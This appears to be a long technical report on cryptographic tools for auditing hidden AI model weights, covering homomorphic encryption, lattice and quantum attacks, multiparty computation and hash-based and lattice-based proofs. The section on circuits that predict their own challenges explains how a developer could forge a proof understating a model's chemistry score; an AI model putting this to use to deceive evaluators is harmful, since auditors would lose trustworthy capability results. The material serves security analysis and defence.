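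*Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) reports encrypted running times for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters and almost no ability in chemistry. Nvidia H100 processors took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each further token. If each of the evaluator's 10,000 chemistry questions took as long as that prompt, the full set would take about 18 months.

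Bootstrapping takes much of the time, but it is getting faster. *High Throughput Meets Low Latency* (2026) reports bootstrapping 32,768 numbers in 6.1 milliseconds on one graphics card, while each bootstrapping step in *MOAI* takes about a second. The faster method keeps only about seven bits of precision and allows only one multiplication before the next bootstrap, so running a language model with it would require bootstrapping much more often.

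TFHE, the main alternative to CKKS, encrypts small numbers one at a time. It can apply any function to them by looking up the answer in a table while it bootstraps. This suits comparisons and decision trees, but each lookup takes roughly ten milliseconds on a processor core, and multiplying two encrypted numbers takes two lookups. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 8 billion multiplications per token, which would take one core about five years. Graphics cards are much faster, but still too slow for this to be practical.

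Jeremy Kun, who works on Google's compiler for homomorphic encryption, presents four example models that he calls small but nontrivial in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project* (2026). An evaluator could realistically test a model of that size under encryption today, but not a frontier language model.

### How designers estimate security

A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds or thousands of dimensions. An attacker can turn LWE samples into a lattice that contains a short vector made from the errors and the secret. In the toy example, this vector would be (1, 2, 3, 5, 1), which consists of the two errors, the secret and an extra 1. With enough samples, the vector made this way is by far the shortest in the lattice, and finding it breaks the encryption.

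The standard attack, an algorithm called BKZ, starts with long vectors that generate the lattice and gradually replaces them with shorter ones. It works on blocks of *β* dimensions and looks for the shortest vector in each. Larger blocks yield shorter vectors but take exponentially longer. The fastest known method for a block is sieving, which collects a huge number of lattice vectors and subtracts pairs that are close together to get shorter ones.

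Sieving takes about 2^(0.292*β*) steps on an ordinary computer. Designers usually assume 2^(0.265*β*) for a quantum computer, which can find the close pairs faster, and later work has lowered the exponent to about 0.257*β*. For 128-bit security against an ordinary computer, *β* must be about 438. The quantum attack then takes about 2^116 steps by the usual formula, or 2^113 by the newer one. Either attack would also have to store about 2^91 vectors, far more than any computer could hold. The formulas leave out smaller factors, so they are better for comparing parameters than for predicting how many steps an attack would take.

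The table uses the 0.292 and 0.265 formulas. The ML-KEM figures come from the designers of Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM.

| Parameters | Total dimension | Size of modulus | Classical estimate | Quantum estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | 512 | 12 bits | 118 bits | 107 bits |
| ML-KEM-768 | 768 | 12 bits | 182 bits | 165 bits |
| ML-KEM-1024 | 1,024 | 12 bits | 256 bits | 232 bits |
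| CKKS in *Cachemir* | 65,536 | 1,763 bits | 128 bits | About 116 bits |

CKKS needs a far larger dimension than ML-KEM because its modulus must be large enough to allow many multiplications. The errors stay small, and the smaller they are relative to the modulus, the less well they hide the secret. The Homomorphic Encryption Standard, published by a group of companies and universities in 2018, therefore sets a maximum modulus for each dimension. At dimension 32,768, it allows 881 bits for 128-bit security and about 610 bits for 192-bit security. A developer whose weights will matter for decades should probably choose the smaller modulus, even though the evaluator will have to bootstrap more often.

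### Why Shor's algorithm doesn't apply

Shor's algorithm finds an exact period, but the errors in LWE mean there isn't one. The closest quantum approach starts with a link Regev found in 2002 between lattice problems and the dihedral coset problem. In this problem, an attacker gets many quantum states, each a superposition of a random number *x* and *x* + *s*, and has to find the shift *s*. Bai, Jangir and colleagues explain in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* (2025) that the translation from LWE produces too few states and too large a modulus for the best general quantum algorithm to beat classical attacks.

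Bai and colleagues found a much faster algorithm for a variant of the problem. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) extends their work with an algorithm that ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found in a conversation with the paper's author. Neither algorithm breaks standard LWE, because both need many more quantum states than anyone can produce from LWE samples. A way to produce more states from those samples, or an algorithm that needs fewer, would remove that obstacle.

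Nobody has proved that LWE is hard. Doing so would also prove that P is not equal to NP, which is still an open question. Regev proved in 2005 that anyone who could solve random LWE problems could use a quantum computer to solve even the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. *Beyond LWE* (2026) describes similar results for Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, but these cover only structured lattices, and even the hardest problems on those might be easier than the ones on general lattices.

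### Shortcuts that weaken the encryption

Homomorphic encryption is more exposed than ordinary lattice encryption because designers take shortcuts to make it practical. Some early homomorphic schemes used NTRU, in which the public key is a quotient *g*/*f* of two polynomials with small coefficients. In 2016, two teams showed that these schemes were much weaker than their designers thought. Multiplying the pair (*f*, *g*) by any small polynomial gives another short vector, so the lattice contains a family of them. If the modulus is very large compared with the degree, a setting called "overstretched", lattice reduction finds this family long before it would find a single short vector. Designers stopped using NTRU for those schemes. NTRU signatures are not affected because their modulus is small.

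CKKS relies on Ring-LWE instead, but its secret key is often mostly zeros, which makes bootstrapping faster. Suppose 64 of the 65,536 entries are nonzero. An attacker can pick a quarter of the positions at random and guess that they are all zero, which is true about once in 100 million tries. A correct guess leaves a problem with a quarter fewer dimensions. If security falls in proportion, from 128 bits to 96, the whole attack takes about 2^123 steps, including the wrong guesses. More sophisticated versions take fewer steps, so designers have to choose larger parameters or use the sparse key only during bootstrapping, with a smaller modulus.

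Machine learning can also help attack LWE when the secret is sparse. *TAPAS* (2025) describes the Cool & Cruel attack, which uses lattice reduction to shrink most of the columns in the samples. It then guesses the secret's entries for the columns that remain large and finds the others by linear regression. Such attacks have matched or beaten classical ones only on weakened versions of LWE with sparse secrets.

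Bootstrapping also requires an assumption called circular security. The evaluator must have a copy of the secret key encrypted under itself, but the standard security argument covers only messages that don't depend on the key. Cryptographers have built artificial schemes that are secure until someone encrypts the key under itself. Nobody knows of an attack on CKKS or TFHE that exploits the encrypted key, but there is no proof that LWE alone rules one out. A developer could avoid the assumption by using a chain of keys, each encrypted under the next. The evaluator would then need a new set of evaluation keys for each successive bootstrap, and running a language model takes many bootstraps.

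### Attacks on lattices since 2024

In April 2024, *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems* (Chen, 2024) claimed to give a fast quantum algorithm for LWE when the errors are small enough relative to the modulus. The algorithm wouldn't have broken the NIST standards, whose errors are relatively large. But homomorphic encryption uses far smaller errors relative to the modulus, so the evaluator's ciphertexts would probably have been among the first to become readable. About a week later, two researchers independently found a mistake in one of the last steps. Chen couldn't fix it and withdrew the claim. *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2024) called this a success for peer review.

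In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had improved the best attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had been under expert review for two years, and the model roughly halved its key strength in 60 hours, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. ACS's *Did Anthropic's AI really just break data encryption?* says that NIST then dropped HAWK. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising when two lattices are the same up to a rotation, so the attack doesn't apply to LWE.

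On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a result that bears more directly on the evaluator's ciphertexts. Using unreleased Claude models, it found a quantum algorithm for some versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. For a fixed number of polynomials of degree *n*, the algorithm's running time is *n*^O(log *n*), which grows far more slowly than an exponential. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a group of independent cryptographers, assessed the result in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest parameters of ML-KEM, while older attacks take little more than 2^100, but CIRG expects improvements to the new attack soon.

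Before this result, the usual argument for ML-KEM was that its structure didn't help attackers. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the Kyber team's security analysis, which treats Module-LWE as plain LWE because the best attacks ignored the structure. The blog objected that structure gives attackers more to work with. The new algorithm supports that objection in theory, because it works only on structured lattices. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, emphasises that it helps only at extremely large degrees, whereas the NIST standards use 256, 512 or 1,024.

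Homomorphic encryption uses polynomials of degree up to 65,536. ML-KEM becomes more secure by using more polynomials of degree 256, but CKKS uses a single polynomial of much higher degree, and the attack gains on older methods as the degree rises. This doesn't mean CKKS is close to breaking. The exponent in the attack's running time grows with the square of the logarithm of the degree, so it is four times as large at 65,536 as at 256. If nothing else changed, the attack would take more than 2^4000 operations, compared with about 2^128 for ordinary lattice reduction. This comparison is crude, because having fewer polynomials should help the attacker and the large modulus might too. CIRG published no estimate for homomorphic encryption.

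According to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, the Ethereum co-founder counts CKKS among the affected schemes and says that only GSW, a very inefficient scheme that uses plain LWE, is unaffected. TFHE is also affected. Its ciphertexts use plain LWE, but its bootstrapping keys normally use a ring version, and breaking those keys would reveal the secret key.

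The evidence on plain LWE is more reassuring. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on mainstream unstructured schemes and no better classical attack on mainstream schemes, structured or unstructured. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that the company became less confident in structured lattices and more confident in unstructured ones. One company's unsuccessful search is weaker evidence than decades of public work, but CIRG considered it meaningful.

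Classical attacks have also advanced in theory. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT takes exponential time. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, count two such disproofs and discuss how much of complexity theory survives them. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, used ChatGPT to turn the result into an attack on Ring-LWE with secrets made of zeros and ones. The attack has no practical effect at any realistic size. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses.

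Other classical results don't depend on the disproof. *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) covers enlarged versions of all seven lattice schemes in the third round of NIST's competition. An earlier algorithm by the same researchers solves some LWE problems in 2^O(*n*/ln ln *n*) steps. At *n* = 65,536, ln ln *n* is only 2.4, so the improvement over an exponential algorithm is small and the constants could easily cancel it.

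None of these results threatens ciphertexts made in 2026, but AI systems found or helped find several of the results between July and November of that year. The developer has to bet that no larger advance will come while the weights still matter.

### When a decrypted answer gives away the key

The developer can also leak the key by sending back test results. In the toy example, it should tell the evaluator only that the bits are 1 and 0. Suppose it sends the unrounded values, 49 and 2. The evaluator subtracts them from its ciphertexts and gets 82 − 49 = 33 and 76 − 2 = 74, which are the products without their errors. It now has two exact equations:

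10*x* + 20*y* = 33 and 7*x* + 30*y* = 74 (modulo 97).

Three times the first equation minus twice the second gives 16*x* = 48, so *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. The evaluator has the secret key and can read all the weights.

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio demonstrated this attack on CKKS in 2021. CKKS is vulnerable because it leaves the encryption error in the result, treating it as part of the normal rounding error. With Ring-LWE, one full-precision result can be enough, because it gives as many equations as the key has entries. Developers can prevent the attack by adding new random noise to each result or rounding it heavily. In the chemistry audit, the developer should return only the letter the model chose.

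A dishonest evaluator could still trick the developer into decrypting the secret key. The evaluator has an encrypted copy of the key for bootstrapping and could disguise pieces of it as test answers. Each four-option answer reveals at most two bits, so 10,000 answers reveal at most 20,000. An ordinary key whose 65,536 entries are each −1, 0 or 1 contains about 104,000 bits, but a key with only 64 nonzero entries contains about 792, few enough to extract in a single audit. The developer therefore has to trust the evaluator or demand proof that each ciphertext came from the agreed test. Such a proof would make an already very slow computation much slower.

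### Weak connections around strong ciphertexts

The CKKS key is about 13 kilobytes and decrypts all 7 terabytes of ciphertext. If the developer copies the key to a backup site over an ordinary connection, the weights are only as secure as that connection.

Many connections still use elliptic curves to establish their encryption key. One side sends *g*^*x*, the other sends *g*^*y*, and both compute *g*^(*xy*). An eavesdropper who recorded the connection in 2026 could use a quantum computer years later to find *x*, compute the same key and read the backup. If the eavesdropper had also recorded the encrypted weights, the homomorphic encryption would no longer protect them.

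A hybrid key exchange avoids this by running an elliptic-curve exchange, usually X25519, alongside ML-KEM. Both sides hash the two resulting secrets together to get the connection's key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges. As a16z crypto explains, ML-KEM protects recorded traffic from future quantum computers, while X25519 still protects it from ordinary computers if ML-KEM turns out to have a flaw. Chrome, Cloudflare, Signal and iMessage already use hybrids. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) reports that post-quantum encryption covered more than 35% of the non-automated web traffic that Cloudflare handled in 2025. ML-KEM-768 adds 2,272 bytes to the 64 that X25519 takes, which is negligible next to terabytes of weights.

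Once quantum computers can break X25519, however, ML-KEM is the only protection left in such a hybrid. Weights that matter for decades need a second method that quantum computers can't break either. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. FrodoKEM, for example, uses plain LWE, and an exchange takes about 31 kilobytes at its middle security level. The developer could also have a courier take a random 256-bit key to its backup site and mix that key into the hash. Using couriers would be impractical for a website with millions of visitors but is easy for one company with two locations.

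### Splitting the weights between several parties

An evaluator can also test hidden weights with multiparty computation, in which several parties compute on data that none of them can see in full. This is usually much faster than homomorphic encryption, but the parties have to exchange a lot of data.

Two-party versions often rely on oblivious transfer, in which the sender offers two messages and the receiver gets one without learning the other or revealing its choice. Suppose the developer has the weight 20 and the evaluator has a secret bit. Working modulo 101, the developer picks 63 at random and offers 63 and 63 + 20 = 83. The evaluator receives 63 if the bit is 0 and 83 if it is 1. Either number looks random to the evaluator, but subtracting the developer's 63 from it gives 20 times the bit, so each party holds a piece of the product of their secrets. They can handle longer numbers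 one bit at a time.

If the oblivious transfer uses elliptic curves, an evaluator that saves the exchange could later decrypt both messages with a quantum computer and subtract 63 from 83 to get the weight. To save time, most systems perform only a few hundred elliptic-curve transfers and use hash functions to stretch them into millions, so breaking those few hundred would expose the whole computation. Replacing them with lattice-based transfers adds little overhead because there are so few.

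With three servers, the parties can avoid hardness assumptions. The developer splits the weight 20 into three random-looking numbers that add up to it modulo 101, such as 63, 11 and 47, which sum to 121. Each server gets a different two of the three. A server that lacks the 47 can't rule out any value for the weight, however much computing power it has. To multiply two split numbers, the servers need nine small products, and at least one server has both factors of each. They add new random numbers to hide these products when they combine them.

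This protection is unconditional only while the servers don't collude, because any two of them together have all three numbers. Each server should delete its numbers after the test, since two of the operators might later merge, or a hacker might steal both of their archives.

The connections also have to be as secure as the splitting. If the developer sends the numbers over elliptic-curve connections, an eavesdropper who recorded enough of that traffic could later decrypt it and add them up. For unconditional secrecy, the parties would have to encrypt the numbers with one-time pads or deliver them by hand. They would also have to protect everything the servers send each other during the calculation.

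### Ciphertexts compared with pairing-based proofs

Homomorphic encryption can't offer unconditional secrecy, whichever assumption it uses. A 13-kilobyte key has about 2^104,000 possible values, so the evaluator's ciphertexts can decrypt to at most that many different models, out of 2^128,000,000,000 possible sets of 8 billion 16-bit weights. The ciphertexts therefore rule out almost all of those sets, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could use the evaluation keys to identify the right one. Only the difficulty of the lattice problem keeps the weights secret, so the problem must stay hard for as long as the weights are worth stealing.

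Anyone who uses a quantum computer to recover the setup secrets behind a Groth16 proof can forge as many proofs as they like, but they learn nothing about the weights from a correctly masked proof. The developer can therefore safely leave that proof in a public archive forever. The developer can't be as sure about the ciphertexts. No known quantum attack can decrypt them, but a single advance against Ring-LWE could expose every copy that the evaluator or an eavesdropper has kept.

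## Proofs built on hash functions and lattices

A Groth16 proof made in 2026 will still hide the weights in 2036, but by then a quantum computer may be able to make forgeries that pass the same check. Proofs built on hash functions avoid this weakness because Shor's algorithm, the quantum attack that threatens Groth16, has no known use against hash functions. These proofs are hundreds of times larger than Groth16 proofs, and cryptographers don't yet know exactly how many checks a verifier needs to make. Lattice-based proofs should be shorter than hash-based ones, but they are still at the research stage.

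### Committing to a polynomial with hashes

A hash-based proof starts like a pairing-based one. The developer writes the model's computation as a table and finds a polynomial for each column. For the neuron with weights 3 and 5, the weight column gave *A*(*X*) = 4 − *X*, again modulo 101.

Two values are enough to determine a line, but the developer calculates four. At the points 2, −2, 20 and −20, the values are 2, 6, −16 and 24. This redundant encoding is a Reed–Solomon code, which CDs and QR codes use to survive scratches. Two different lines agree at one point at most, so a developer switching to another line would have to change at least three of the four values. The rate of the code is the ratio of necessary values to calculated values, here 1/2.

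The developer then hashes each value together with a random salt, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single 32-byte hash remains. The hashes form a Merkle tree, and the last one, called the root, is the commitment. To reveal one value, the developer sends the value, its salt and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For a tree with four million values, that is 22 hashes, or 704 bytes.

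A root can commit the developer to any list of numbers, including random ones. The verifier therefore has to check that the values come from a low-degree polynomial, without reading them all. The usual method is FRI, which Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues published in 2018.

### Folding and spot checks

FRI repeatedly folds the polynomial into one with half as many coefficients. In *FRI and Proximity Proofs*, Boneh explains that the prover separates the even powers of *X* from the odd ones and combines the two parts using a random number *r* from the verifier. For *A*(*X*) = 4 − *X*, the even part is 4 and the odd part is −1. If *r* = 3, the folded polynomial is the constant 4 + 3 × (−1) = 1.

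The verifier can check a fold from two values, because

folded value at *s*² = (*f*(*s*) + *f*(−*s*))/2 + *r* · (*f*(*s*) − *f*(−*s*))/(2*s*).

This gives (2 + 6)/2 + 3 × (2 − 6)/4 = 1 at *s* = 2 and (−16 + 24)/2 + 3 × (−16 − 24)/40 = 1 at *s* = 20. The two results match, as they should for a constant. A polynomial with a million coefficients takes 20 folds. The prover commits to each folded list before learning the next *r*, and the verifier reads the last list in full.

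Suppose a cheat changes the value at 2 from 2 to 50. The fold at that pair becomes 28 + 3 × 11 = 61, while the other pair still gives 1. If the cheat sends 61 and 1, the verifier sees that the result isn't constant. If the cheat sends 1 and 1 instead, the verifier finds the mismatch if it checks the pair 2 and −2, which a random check does half the time. zkSecurity's *Why does FRI work?* points out that cheating in a later round is more likely to be caught, because a false value there affects more of the possible starting points.

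A few spot checks can't find one wrong value among four million, so FRI proves only that the list is close to a low-degree polynomial. This is enough because the verifier can treat the nearby polynomial as the committed one. To prove that *A*(7) = −3, the prover divides *A*(*X*) + 3 by *X* − 7, as in a KZG opening, and uses FRI to show that the quotient has low degree. A false value would leave a remainder, so the quotient would fail the test. The proof uses no pairing and has no setup secret that someone could steal.

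### How many checks make 128 bits

Let *δ* be the fraction of values that a cheating prover would have to change to reach the nearest valid polynomial. One spot check misses the cheating with probability at most 1 − *δ*, and *m* independent checks all miss it with probability at most (1 − *δ*)^*m*. At a rate of 1/4, designers can prove that FRI works for *δ* up to about 0.5. Each check then misses with probability 1/2, so 128 checks reduce the probability to 2^−128. At a rate of 1/2, *δ* is only about 0.29 and the verifier needs 256 checks, though the prover calculates half as many values.

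The number of checks largely determines the size of the proof. With four million values and folding in halves, one check needs about 231 hashes across all the trees, so 128 checks need 946 kilobytes. Folding eight ways at once reduces the number of trees, which lowers this to about 70 hashes per check and 287 kilobytes in total. Neither total includes the opened values. Provers reduce the size further by sending shared hashes only once.

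An archived proof has no verifier to choose *r* or the spot checks, so the prover derives them by hashing the statement and all its commitments so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. This lets a dishonest prover retry in private, changing a commitment slightly and hashing again until the spot checks miss every false value. Someone who makes 2^80 attempts against a 128-bit proof has about one chance in 2^48 of success. Boneh advises against going below 120 bits.

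Designers can slow down each cheating attempt by "grinding", which requires the prover to find a number that makes the hash start with, say, 20 zero bits before it learns the spot checks. An honest prover does this once, in about a million hashes, but a cheat has to repeat it for every attempt, so 108 checks are enough instead of 128.

Fiat–Shamir can make protocols with several rounds less secure. Suppose a cheater has a one in 2^64 chance of passing each of two rounds. With a live verifier, the chance of passing both is one in 2^128. With Fiat–Shamir, the cheater can retry the first round until it succeeds, keep the result, and then retry the second, which takes only about 2^65 attempts in total. According to *Fiat-Shamir Security of FRI and Related SNARKs*, even a two-round protocol can lose more than 30% of its security in bits this way. The paper addresses this problem for FRI by analysing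 its Fiat–Shamir version directly.

Programmers also have to include every required value in the hash. One verifier for KZG proofs left the opening proofs out of the hash for its last challenge, so a malicious prover could have forged a proof for any public input. A security audit found the mistake before it did any known harm.

### What a quantum attacker gains

The first assumption behind these proofs is collision resistance. A cheat who could find two lists with the same Merkle root could choose between them after seeing the spot checks. If someone found a fast collision method in 2036, a salted-hash commitment from the chemistry audit would still hold, but the proof could no longer be trusted, because a forger could build new trees with collisions and use them to make a false proof about the old commitment.

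The second assumption is that the hash behaves like a random oracle, an ideal random function that people can query but can't look inside. Attackers with quantum computers can run a public hash function on many inputs in superposition, so cryptographers use a quantum version of the random oracle model that allows such queries. In 2019, Alessandro Chiesa, Peter Manohar and Nicholas Spooner proved that hash-based proofs of this general kind remain sound in that model. *On Quantum Simulation-Soundness*, by Abdolmaleki, Chevalier and colleagues, proves a stronger property for Fiat–Shamir proofs: seeing simulated proofs, even of false statements, doesn't help a quantum attacker forge a new one.

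Grover's algorithm still speeds up the search for lucky spot checks. Against a 128-bit proof, it needs about 2^64 steps instead of 2^128, and 20 bits of grinding slow the search by a factor of only about a thousand. But the steps have to run in sequence. If each needed just a thousand consecutive Toffoli gates, at Google's assumed 15 microseconds per gate, the search would take about nine billion years. A developer who wants a larger margin can double the number of checks.

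Secrecy also changes when a developer moves from Groth16 to hashes. Every spot check reveals values calculated from the weights, so the prover has to add enough random coefficients to mask them all. Salts protect the unopened values, but if the salts are short, an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every combination, so the secrecy is no longer unconditional. Salts somewhat longer than the hash largely restore it and add only a few kilobytes to the proof. Developers who switch to protect soundness should check that their tools include masking, because many hash-based tools were built to make proofs short and leave it out.

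### The conjectures that failed in 2025

A real table has many columns, and testing each separately would take too long. The prover therefore adds them up with random multipliers, *u*₀ + *r* · *u*₁ + *r*² · *u*₂ and so on, and runs FRI once on the total. But errors in different columns can cancel. If, at the same point, one column is wrong by 6 and the next is wrong by −2, the errors disappear from the total when *r* = 3.

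A theorem from 2020 shows that such luck is rare as long as *δ* is below about 1 − √*ρ*, where *ρ* is the rate. Designers wanted a larger *δ* because it means fewer checks. Many assumed that such luck stays rare almost up to 1 − *ρ*, the most that any test could achieve. At a rate of 1/4, this assumption raises *δ* from 0.5 to 0.75. Each check then has an error of 1/4, and 64 checks appear to give 128 bits.

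In November 2025, three papers showed within about a week that this assumption was false close to the limit. *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved versions of it that underlie FRI and its successors DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR, and proposed weaker replacements. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Four of its five authors had helped propose one of the conjectures. The third paper was by Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen.

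*Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity* (Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck, 2026) later gave a simpler counterexample. It constructs two columns that are not both close to valid polynomials, although many of their combinations are. The number of lucky multipliers grows exponentially as *δ* approaches the limit. *Small-field hash-based SNARGs are less sound than conjectured* (Fenzi and Sanso, 2025) found weaknesses in proofs that calculate with small numbers, which designers like for their speed.

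zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* estimates the consequences for proofs in use. Moving to the nearest settings that nobody has refuted makes proofs 2–3% larger at most, which would raise 64 checks to about 66. Moving to settings with a mathematical proof of security doubles the size of the proofs and the time needed to verify them. The prover's work hardly changes, because most of it goes into calculating and hashing the values, not answering spot checks.

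The same number of checks can therefore support two very different security claims. According to the documentation of Plonky3, a library for building hash-based proofs, developers should calculate security from a proven bound unless they explicitly state a conjecture. At a rate of 1/4, 64 checks provide 128 bits of security by the old rule of thumb but only 64 bits by the proven bound.

Kadianakis (2025), in *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*, writes for the Ethereum Foundation that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80. An attacker making 10^18 attempts a second would break 80 bits in about two weeks. Kadianakis set teams building proof systems for Ethereum a target of 100 provable bits with proofs of at most 600 KiB by the end of May 2026, and 128 provable bits with proofs of at most 300 KiB by the end of that year.

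Mathematicians may still close part of the gap. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) surveys what remains unknown, and the Ethereum Foundation is offering up to a million dollars in prizes for answers. In August 2026, the foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* announced a public contest in which people use AI agents to raise the proven security of one code to 128 bits. A program checks every proof, so incorrect proofs can't get onto the leaderboard.

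The verification procedure for an audit file from 2026 is fixed, so if the developer chose 64 checks, it will always accept 64, even if the conjecture behind that number fails. A blockchain could respond by requiring more checks. The proven settings are therefore the better choice for a record meant to last ten years, though they might add a few hundred kilobytes to the file.

### A circuit that predicts its own challenges

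*How to Prove False Statements*, published in January 2025 by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, describes an attack that needs neither a quantum computer nor a weakness in the hash function. It targets proofs that combine Fiat–Shamir with the Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum (GKR) protocol, which checks a computation layer by layer from the output back to the input. GKR is attractive for neural networks because the prover commits only to the secret input, not to all the intermediate values.

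Suppose a circuit has two outputs and the prover falsely claims that both are 0. The verifier picks a random *r* and combines the outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂ into one number, (1 − *r*) · *y*₁ + *r* · *y*₂. If *r* = 3, outputs of 3 and 2 give −2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 0, the same result as two zeros. A prover who knew *r* in advance could therefore pass off 3 and 2 as zeros.

With Fiat–Shamir, *r* is a hash of the prover's commitment and the claimed output. The circuit can calculate that hash itself by computing the commitment to its secret input and hashing the result. It then outputs two numbers that cancel for that *r*, so the proof passes even though the claim is false.

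The attack doesn't contradict the security proofs in the random-oracle model. Those proofs assume an ideal random function, which can't be built into a circuit because it has no program, whereas SHA-256 has one. The attack is harder to use against systems that commit to every intermediate value, because the circuit would have to predict a hash that depends on its own calculations.

Khovratovich and colleagues went further and showed that, for any circuit and any output, they could build a second circuit that computes the same function but comes with an acceptable proof of the chosen output. In the chemistry audit, the developer could supply such a circuit for running the model and counting its correct answers. The auditor would get the right count on every test of the circuit, yet the developer could still prove a score of 30% for a model that scored 90%. Auditors should therefore compile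 the circuit themselves from a published description of the architecture. Looking for suspicious hashing isn't enough, because an audit circuit may have a good reason to hash the weights.

Several machine-learning provers use GKR or parts of it, including zkCNN for image classifiers, zkGPT for language models, zkRNN for recurrent networks, and Expander, the engine behind the company Polyhedra's zkPyTorch. Lagrange's DeepProve uses a related method for its lookup tables. The attack needs a specially built circuit, so it doesn't invalidate honest proofs about ordinary neural networks. Developers can defend against it by choosing a hash that takes more consecutive steps than the circuit can perform. Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another defence in 2025, a modified Fiat–Shamir transform that should block this family of attacks with little extra work.

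### Poseidon and other proof-friendly hashes

Provers often have to hash inside a proof, for example to show that the secret weights match a public commitment. SHA-256 is inconvenient here because it operates on individual bits, while proof systems calculate with large numbers. Hashing one 64-byte block with SHA-256 takes roughly 25,000 multiplications in a typical circuit. Poseidon, a hash function that Khovratovich and four colleagues designed for proofs, takes a few hundred for about the same amount of data. Hashing the 26 gigabytes of weights in a 13-billion-parameter model therefore takes about a hundred billion multiplications with Poseidon, instead of ten trillion with SHA-256.

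Each round of Poseidon adds constants to a few large numbers, raises some or all of them to a small power, often the fifth, and mixes them together. An attacker can write the whole function as a polynomial equation and try to solve it. When the power is five, each round multiplies the equation's degree by five, so a common version with 64 rounds has a degree of about 5^64, or 2^149. An equation of that degree is far too hard to solve directly, but skipping a round would cut the degree by a factor of five.

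The Ethereum Foundation has offered bounties for breaking versions of Poseidon with fewer rounds. In 2025, Antonio Sanso and Giuseppe Vitto, among others, broke some of these versions with faster ways of finding the roots of very large polynomials. The full versions were well beyond the reach of these methods. At the CRYPTO conference in 2024, Augustin Bariant and colleagues presented an algebraic attack called FreeLunch that undermined the claimed security of some full versions of three Poseidon competitors, Griffin, Anemoi and Arion. They solved a version of Griffin with seven of its ten rounds in under four hours on a single processor core.

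Poseidon dates from 2019 and SHA-256 from 2001, and the simple algebra that makes Poseidon fast also gives attackers more structure to exploit. A proof for an archive can often avoid Poseidon. The developer can build the Merkle trees with SHA-256 and use the root of the encoded weights as *com*. The proof then refers to that root directly, so no circuit has to hash the weights. Avoiding Poseidon is harder when one proof has to verify another, because the verifying proof's circuit must recompute the other proof's hashes.

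### Lattice-based proofs

Lattice-based proofs replace the Merkle tree with a commitment made of ordinary sums. For example, to commit to the weights 1, 3 and 2 using the public numbers 31, 45 and 72, the developer computes 31 × 1 + 45 × 3 + 72 × 2 = 310 and reduces it modulo 101 to get the commitment, 7.

Anyone can find other numbers that give 7. For example, 10, 0 and 0 work, because 31 × 10 is also 310. The scheme therefore accepts only small numbers, say from 0 to 3, and within that limit 1, 3 and 2 are the only solution. In a real scheme, with thousands of numbers, other small solutions exist but should be infeasible to find. If someone found two small solutions, subtracting one from the other would produce a list of small numbers, not all zero, that gives 0 when combined with the public numbers. Finding such a list is the short-integer-solution problem (SIS), which is closely related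 to LWE.

Unlike Merkle roots, these commitments can be added together. LaBRADOR, which Ward Beullens and Gregor Seiler published in 2023, uses this property to shrink a claim repeatedly. Its proofs are about 58 kilobytes for a computation with a million constraints, but verifying one takes time proportional to the size of the computation. Greyhound, by Ngoc Khanh Nguyen and Seiler (2024), is a polynomial commitment that could replace KZG. An opening is about 53 kilobytes for a polynomial with a billion coefficients, and the verifier's work grows only with the square root of the number of coefficients.

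Folding schemes such as LatticeFold, by Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen, merge many claims into one, so that the prover has to prove only the last claim in full. This would suit a language model, which repeats nearly the same calculation for every layer and every word. The difficulty is keeping the numbers within a size limit. If the prover merges the weights (1, 3, 2) with (2, 1, 3) using the multiplier 3, it gets (7, 6, 11), which exceeds the limit. It therefore splits each number into its base-4 digits and continues with (3, 2, 3) and (1, 1, 2), which are within the limit. The prover has to do this splitting at every merge.

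To hide the weights, the developer adds small random numbers to the committed list. If it adds enough of them, the commitment hides the weights even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. Adding fewer saves space but makes the hiding depend on LWE, so a break would expose the weights as well as allow forgeries. LaBRADOR and Greyhound also use structured lattices, which cryptographers have become more cautious about since the November 2026 results.

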